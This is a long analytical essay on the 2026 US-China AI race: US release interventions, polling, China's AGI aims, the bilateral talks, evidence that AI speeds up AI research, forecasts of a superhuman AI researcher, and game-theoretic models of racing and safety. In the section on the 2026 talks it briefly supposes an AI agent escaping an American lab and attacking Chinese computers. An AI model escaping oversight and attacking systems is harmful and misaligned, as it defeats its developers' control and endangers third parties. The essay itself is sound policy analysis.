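The Trump administration's actions in 2026 fit poorly with the argument that the race calls for deregulation. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal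 publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

The government took the best models from Anthropic, a leading American lab, off the market for 19 days, two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. It would hardly have done so if it believed every week of speed mattered. Waiting out the full 30-day window would also delay a company by about a quarter of a four-month lag, or nearly half of the 64 days by which K3.1 Pro trailed. But these measures mostly delay customers, since Anthropic could keep training new models while the old ones were unavailable.

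The choice of export controls suggests another reading, in which the government was still racing but wanted above all to keep powerful models away from foreigners. That fits Amodei's version of the race better than Sacks's, since the world can't run on American models that Washington has withdrawn. It is hard to be more certain about the motive because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

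President Trump's statements have varied. In the autumn, he resisted calls to slow AI development, including some from leaders of AI companies, because China might gain an advantage. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

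Taken literally, the condition about China would allow many guardrails, because the United States is ahead. A rule that delayed American labs by a month would not put them far behind anyone. In practice, the administration has preferred to intervene case by case rather than publish rules, which lets it restrict a particular model while still opposing regulation.

### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

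Many Americans accept that there is a race, but fewer seem to accept that it rules out regulation. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Three times as many respondents thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, although nearly all measurements put the United States ahead.

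Competing with China ranks fairly low among Americans' priorities for AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Polls that force people to choose between safety and the lead give less consistent results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a September Politico poll, people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).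 The wording may explain some of the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slowing down". The timing may also have contributed, because Kimi K3 came out between the two polls.

Making people choose between only two options may also exaggerate the conflict. TIME reported on an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans that offered a third option, development with guardrails, and most respondents wanted that.

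None of this evidence shows whether hearing AI development described as a race changes people's minds. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who know AI better care more about American leadership in it, even after accounting for age, sex and education. They may have picked up the race framing while learning about AI, or people who care about AI may think that leading in it matters.

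The best experimental evidence dates back to 2018, when researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, one article quoted a national security official on the need to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

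Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's views, perhaps because everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was beginning. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who haven't just read about one.

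The survey also covered military spending and cooperation with China, and many people supported both. It did not cover safety rules for AI companies. To test directly whether hearing about China's progress changes support for such rules, researchers could tell a random half of the participants about that progress, then ask everyone whether they support a specific rule, such as a 30-day government review before release.

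## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

The leaders of several Chinese companies say their companies want to build AGI. The Chinese government's published plans barely mention AGI and are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. Nothing visible from outside China looks like a national programme to reach AGI before the United States, although a secret one would be hard to spot and the government could change its mind.

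### What company leaders want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, the writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with the same goal. He named three milestones on the way: handling very long texts, modelling the world from images and video as well as text, and a general design that can keep improving itself without human help. Z.ai's leaders have also said they want to pursue AGI, according to Transformer.

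Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has stated the most ambitious goal. In September 2025 he called AGI only a starting point and *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, the ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Wu had made AGI the company's primary objective, and lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence.

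Talk of AGI attracts engineers and investors, so what companies spend is better evidence of their aims than what their leaders say. Transformer notes that Z.ai had raised around $2 billion through funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a small budget doesn't prove a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that, with fewer chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on ever more computing power. That reasoning would no longer apply if chips became plentiful.

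Some Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. People who hold this view have more reason to work on robots than to try to build the next language model before OpenAI does.

A Chinese company can also want to build AGI without wanting China to have it first. Gul describes Chinese companies as competing as hard with one another as with foreign ones, so DeepSeek would presumably mind losing to Alibaba at least as much as losing to Google.

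### What the government has planned

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025). The targets are about adoption. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and it wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, including details such as farm machinery, elder care and bidding for public contracts. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it.

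The State Council called for breakthroughs in extremely large computing clusters, and for research into new model designs and more efficient training. An AGI programme would need these, but so would a country that wants AI agents nearly everywhere by 2030.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted by the legislature in March 2026, mentions AGI. The plan sets the direction of Chinese policy from 2026 to 2030. Under it, the government will encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as worded in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

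The five-year plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence of its 140 pages, according to the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which concludes that the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean. They may just as well have understood but not believed AGI was close. Costigan points out that AGI is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, and takes this to mean that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal.

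Costigan and Transformer add that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a machine equal to a person. I would not put much weight on this, since Xinhua's translators chose "artificial general intelligence".

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI two years later, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

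Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the central government's tone in the plan "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that the plan is partly meant to stop local governments from wasting money on unneeded data centers.

The Chinese government may still care about frontier research. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes Beijing as putting broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research, which leaves room for both. But the government has published detailed targets for using AI and none for reaching AGI.

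### Is the race a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

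In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that conclusion and largely agree, though more cautiously. They write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

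Critics of the claim that China is racing to build AGI worry mostly that it could come true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that the United States intends to dominate them with AGI, they have a reason to start their own programme. A little evidence suggests that American rhetoric already affects Chinese debates. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, told Transformer about a remark by a Chinese participant there. The participant said that the opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is consistent with the critics' argument.

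The argument makes claims about both who spread the story and whether it is true, but evidence for the first doesn't establish the second. Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" may have been a sales pitch, but it could still be true. The argument's supporters also overlap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and the Transformer article is based largely on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The specialists who read the five-year plan and found little interest in AGI are more useful as independent support.

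Both governments think they are in a technological competition, so "Western story" is also too strong if it means that only Americans think they are competing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute found military metaphors in China's five-year plan, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and references to "fierce international competition". Chinese state media and commentators claimed in summer 2026 that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). But the idea that the competition ends when somebody builds AGI is much more common in the United States.

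### Evidence on the other side

The Chinese state spends heavily on AI. Charles Sun of Yale reports in DigiChina's collection that some data centers using Chinese-made processors had their power costs cut by up to half, and that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society adds that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%.

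But the money mostly supports chips, data centers and adoption, and Sun says the state isn't directing companies to build particular models. A government preparing a Manhattan Project would take away companies' freedom to choose their technical approach, but Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the plan gives leading companies more of that freedom on state-funded projects.

The military evidence is similar. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritizes the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, autonomous systems and networked information. The State Council also wants to use AI to protect national security. These are good reasons for other countries to worry about Chinese AI, but drones that pick out targets and software that sorts through intelligence don't require AGI.

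Restrictions on Chinese AI researchers show that Beijing considers them strategically important, but don't show what it wants them to build. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. According to the Journal, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them as a bargaining chip. Both fears would make sense for any valuable technology.

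Beijing's aims may also be changing faster than its documents. The previous five-year plan mentioned AI six times and the new one 52 times, by Chorzempa's count. The government adopted the new plan a month before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large jumps in hacking ability, so it doesn't reflect Chinese leaders' reaction to them. Since then, officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models and drafted export controls on them. I think this is the best reason to doubt that China's published aims still fully describe its intentions.

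### How to recognise a state programme

A government that wanted to reach AGI first would probably have to take several expensive steps, some of them visible, that companies competing for customers would not.

| Sign | What a state programme would probably do | What is visible in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Give one project a large share of the best chips | Many companies with their own chips, and a state network that shares spare capacity |
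| Chip purchases | Buy every foreign chip it legally could | China restricted imports of the H20, and has ordered few H200s |
| Research staff | Move the best people into one organization | They work for rival companies, with some limits on travel |
| Secrecy | Stop publishing methods | Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3 |
| Open releases | Keep the best models private | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights; Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed |

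Chip purchases are probably the most informative sign, because a country that turns chips down gives up computing power it could use for AI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought AGI would decide who dominates the world, would buy foreign chips now and worry about its own chip industry later. China has mostly put its own chip industry first. The figure for the H200 should be treated with some caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His government had reason to play down the sales, which critics at home opposed. Chinese officials may also have expected smuggled chips and rented data centers abroad to be enough.

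Transformer says that any serious state effort to build AGI would require centralized computing power, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize it. The national network comes closest, but Schaefer describes it as a way to send work to data centers with idle chips. That helps many small users but not a frontier training run, which needs its chips in one place. The government's interest in extremely large clusters, expressed in the plan, would matter more if it built one and gave it to a single project.

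China might be able to hide an AGI project that used a tenth of the country's computing power, or 280,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate. At a third of their top speed, those chips could do as much computation in about two months as Epoch AI speculatively estimates went into training Grok 4. The uncertainty in the national total is much larger than a tenth, so counting chips wouldn't reveal that these were missing. The site would need several hundred megawatts of electricity and would be visible to satellites, but it could pass for an ordinary commercial data center.

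It would be hard to hide the researchers working on a secret AGI project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If the leading researchers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing at about the same time, that would be a similar warning, but this hasn't happened. Alibaba's decision to close one model is weak evidence of a secret project because the company has obvious commercial reasons for it.

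China probably doesn't have a large, centralized programme to build AGI at the moment. It might have a small secret one, and the companies' own efforts would give the state a good starting point if it decided to take them over.

### The talks of 2026

When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Teams from the two countries discussed AI again in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

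The Washington summit produced the firmest result. On September 26, both governments issued statements saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement had little detail. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what exactly it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

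In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

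Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The spoken and written accounts of the year's agreements compare as follows.

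| Subject | What officials said | What appeared in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both sides agreed to it in September | Both governments' statements |
| Dialogue on AI | Both sides agreed to it in May | China's September statement, with a session planned for November |
| Guardrails | Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" | No details; China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control" |
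| Military use | Bessent said humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | Nothing in the statements released after Shenzhen |

The Chinese wording on human control comes from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that the military agreement was missing from the written statements.

Bessent's description of that agreement is loose, too. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act alone in "major" military actions. The second version might allow a drone to choose its own target, for example. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and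 the White House put that one in writing.

If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call through the channel might still stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But none of the reported agreements limits how large a model either country can train, how many chips it can use or what it can release, so both governments could keep every promise they made in 2026 and still develop AI as fast as possible. After Shenzhen, Bessent still insisted that American labs had to keep their lead.

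The talks therefore provide little evidence about whether China would accept real limits. Even a Chinese offer to cap the size of training runs would be ambiguous, because a cap can help the side that is behind catch up. An offer to let American inspectors into China's largest data centers would be much stronger evidence, because inspections could expose any secret AGI programme. The public accounts of the 2026 talks mention no such offer from either side.

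## Would reaching AGI first bring lasting power?

People who want to race to AGI often believe that a lead of a few months could become permanent. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research grew much stronger during 2026, but there is much weaker evidence that one country could keep that speed-up to itself or use it to control a nuclear-armed rival.

The prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", in the definition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. Reaching AGI first would bring one only if all of these are true:

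1. AI makes AI research much faster.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. This is called *recursive self-improvement*, and a very fast version of it an *intelligence explosion*.
3. Rivals can't copy the leader's progress or speed up in the same way.
4. The leader can turn better AI into military or economic control before anyone stops it, and can then keep that control.

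### How much does AI speed up AI research?

OpenAI gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and estimated that they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

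OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The success rate also doesn't measure time saved, and a researcher who has to check every result and redo half of them may not save much. Work that agents can't do limits the speed-up too. A commenter on a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and that work gets no faster, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

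OpenAI's staff value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. But researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training.

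The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

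Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Public releases alone are also inconclusive, because they fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

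AI probably speeds up research at one leading lab, perhaps by a lot, but there isn't good evidence that it has doubled the pace of the whole industry.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Cotra attributes progress to two sources, more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

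Finding better methods takes researchers and chips for their experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, both matter equally:

speed of improvement = √(research labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the speed with the same chips therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's full range is four to nine times. The figure rises to perhaps ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which is close to that, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

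Cotra takes this as a warning, because researchers who already work ten times as fast could soon work much faster. But by the same formula, reaching four times the old rate of progress would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the original labour, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. An explosion happens only if each generation of AI adds enough labour to produce the next increase. If more thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra labour stops helping once all the chips are in use.

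METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't easily evaluate this finding.

### When might AI take over the research?

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its AI and fire every human researcher than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

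They used several methods, which mostly agree.

| Method | When the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the trend in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
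| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement means less than it appears to because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, and the group calls METR's report its biggest source. If AI's contribution at Anthropic is smaller than METR thinks, several of these dates would all change.

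The group's record is mixed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had improved at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly further. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, which is the speedup they now think METR found. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also suggests that the model isn't very reliable.

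Other forecasts give much later dates. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, so the same experts might well give an earlier date now. A country that expects the decisive period to start in 2027 has to worry about being a few months behind, but if it expects that period in the 2040s, it has time to overtake the leader several times.

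### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose a leader starts with six points, a follower starts with none, and both gain one point a month. After a year the leader has 18 points and the follower has 12. The leader had 12 points six months earlier, so the follower is still six months behind.

Now suppose the leader's speed doubles at the start of the year. The leader ends the year with 30 points and the follower still has 12, so the gap in capability has tripled to 18 points. The lag has grown only to nine months, because the leader passed 12 points in March. At its own speed, the follower would need another 18 months to reach 30.

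The other rows of this table add different ways for the follower to benefit.

| What happens during the year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old speed | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| The follower also doubles once it has 6 points | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| The follower distills, which closes 10% of the gap each month | 30 | 21 | 9 | 4.4 |
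| The follower gets the leader's weights three months late | 30 | 24 | 6 | 3 |

In the third row, the follower speeds up when it reaches the capability level at which the leader sped up. The lag returns to six months, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the capability gap is double what it was. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. With distillation, the lag falls below its original six months, but the capability gap still grows.

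The scenario in the last row could happen through open release or theft. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, so for now a Chinese follower would have to steal them, and keep stealing new versions to stay current.

Distillation and open release don't help a follower if the leader keeps its best models internal, because the follower can't access them. A company in an intelligence explosion would have good reason to do that, and could still use the models for its own research. The follower would then be back in the second row, unless it stole the weights or sped up on its own.

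### Could one side keep the speed-up to itself?

So far there is little sign that American labs have pulled away in this way. If the leader alone had doubled its speed when Anthropic's acceleration began, around October 2025, the three-month lag estimated by Epoch AI would have grown to 7.5 months by October 2026. Epoch's average for 2026 is four months, although the 17-benchmark analysis found a growing gap.

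Chinese labs may have sped up too, since they can also use coding agents, or they may have kept close by copying. Less reassuringly, much of the American acceleration may be in models that nobody outside the labs has seen.

The shortage of chips could hurt Chinese labs much more once AI does most of the research. Under Cotra's formula, a Chinese lab with as many researchers as its American rival but a tenth of the chips for experiments would find improvements about a third as fast (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). If AI agents replaced the researchers, the lab would also have only a tenth of the labour, because agents run on chips, and it would find improvements a tenth as fast (√(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1). This is probably the best argument that an American lead could grow, and it doesn't depend on anyone reaching AGI by a particular date.

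Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counter that the leader can't keep its models safe from theft. On a widely used five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Moving up takes longer than a few months. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect the intelligence explosion soon, think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the weights.

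Supporters of racing can reply that theft is a reason to improve security, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over. Stolen models also lose value faster when progress is fast. In the example, a three-month-old copy is six points behind instead of three. But one successful theft during the explosion could give the follower its own automated researcher, and then its speed would rise too.

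### Would better AI give control over other countries?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a single level of AI at which its owner can dominate everyone just below it. They imagine numbered capability levels, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, being first to AGI would not be enough without a very large lead. The best reply from those who favor racing is that recursive self-improvement could produce such a lead, as in the second row of the table. Nobody knows how large the lead would have to be, or how it would show up on any current benchmark.

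A large lead in software also has to be turned into physical power, such as weapons, which take factories, materials and testing to build. A rival's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities after being attacked is very hard to conquer. Some writers think advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

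Some researchers think AI is likely to do a century's worth of research in a decade. If it does, factories might also improve much faster than they do now. This is a serious counterargument over ten years, but it's much less convincing over six months, about the length of the lead people are racing to protect.

The closest historical example doesn't support the idea of a permanent advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one built with the help of stolen designs. That monopoly didn't let the United States control the Soviet Union. Supporters of racing to AGI can fairly object that the United States had few bombs at first, and that an atomic bomb can't help design a better one, as AGI might.

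### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to invent things first gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power from a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computers, by spreading it through many industries. That takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each use.

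In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in new chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues this was because American companies spread machine tools and standardized parts much more widely, helped by a larger supply of mechanical engineers. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips without overtaking the United States, where businesses adopted computers more broadly.

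Ding and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to armies in a 2023 paper. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

On this view, China's targets for AI adoption and its cheap open models may matter more than who reaches AGI first. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so China would not necessarily win.

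AGI might spread faster than earlier technologies. A factory that bought an electric motor needed engineers to redesign the building around it, but an AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work could do the redesign itself, train the staff and write the software. If so, the decades Ding describes might shrink to years, and the inventor could be the first to benefit. But companies would still have to buy equipment and decide what they trust AI to do, and governments would have to change laws. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for AI that helps workers, and weakens as AI comes closer to replacing them.

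### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

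For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project in time, know when it would be too late to act, be able to stop the work and be willing to accept the consequences. Each of these is doubtful. METR needed 11 weeks of access inside Anthropic to estimate how fast it was improving, and a foreign government would have to make that estimate from outside. A leader could also make its work harder to stop by spreading it over many sites and keeping copies of its weights.

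A single attack would probably only delay the leader. Suppose a rival shuts down the leader in the example at the end of the year, when the leader is 18 points ahead. The follower gains a point a month, so the shutdown would have to last 18 months for it to catch up. The Stuxnet worm, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

These weaknesses are the best reply available to advocates of racing, and they mean that sabotage can't be relied on to prevent dominance. But the leader can't count on the threat failing either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country can currently rule out a missile strike on a data center by a well-armed adversary. Even if that possibility doesn't deter the leader, it makes racing more dangerous.

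### Does the prize invite war?

Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared being overtaken, and that a race to AGI could give them the same reason. AI could make such fears worse because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments might look at the same models and each conclude that it would win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China already risk fighting over it.

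The paper also gives good reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may think superintelligence is science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over computers that seem to be doing no harm. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in the balance of power than the one racers hope for.

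Supporters of racing can reply that nuclear weapons would prevent such an attack, and that holding back is no safer if the other side keeps going. But the first reply weakens their case. If China's leaders would let America build AGI because they fear its nuclear weapons, American leaders should also hesitate to use AGI to dominate a nuclear-armed China. Racing works only if nuclear deterrence protects the leader while it builds AGI and stops protecting other countries soon after it succeeds.

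## Why might a race reduce safety?

A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives its rivals time to overtake it. If it cares enough about winning, it will test less, and its rivals then have the same reason to test less. Researchers have built mathematical models of this, and in most of them competition lowers safety. The models differ on whether a bigger lead, better information or more safety research helps.

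### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

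A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for the team if e is 1.

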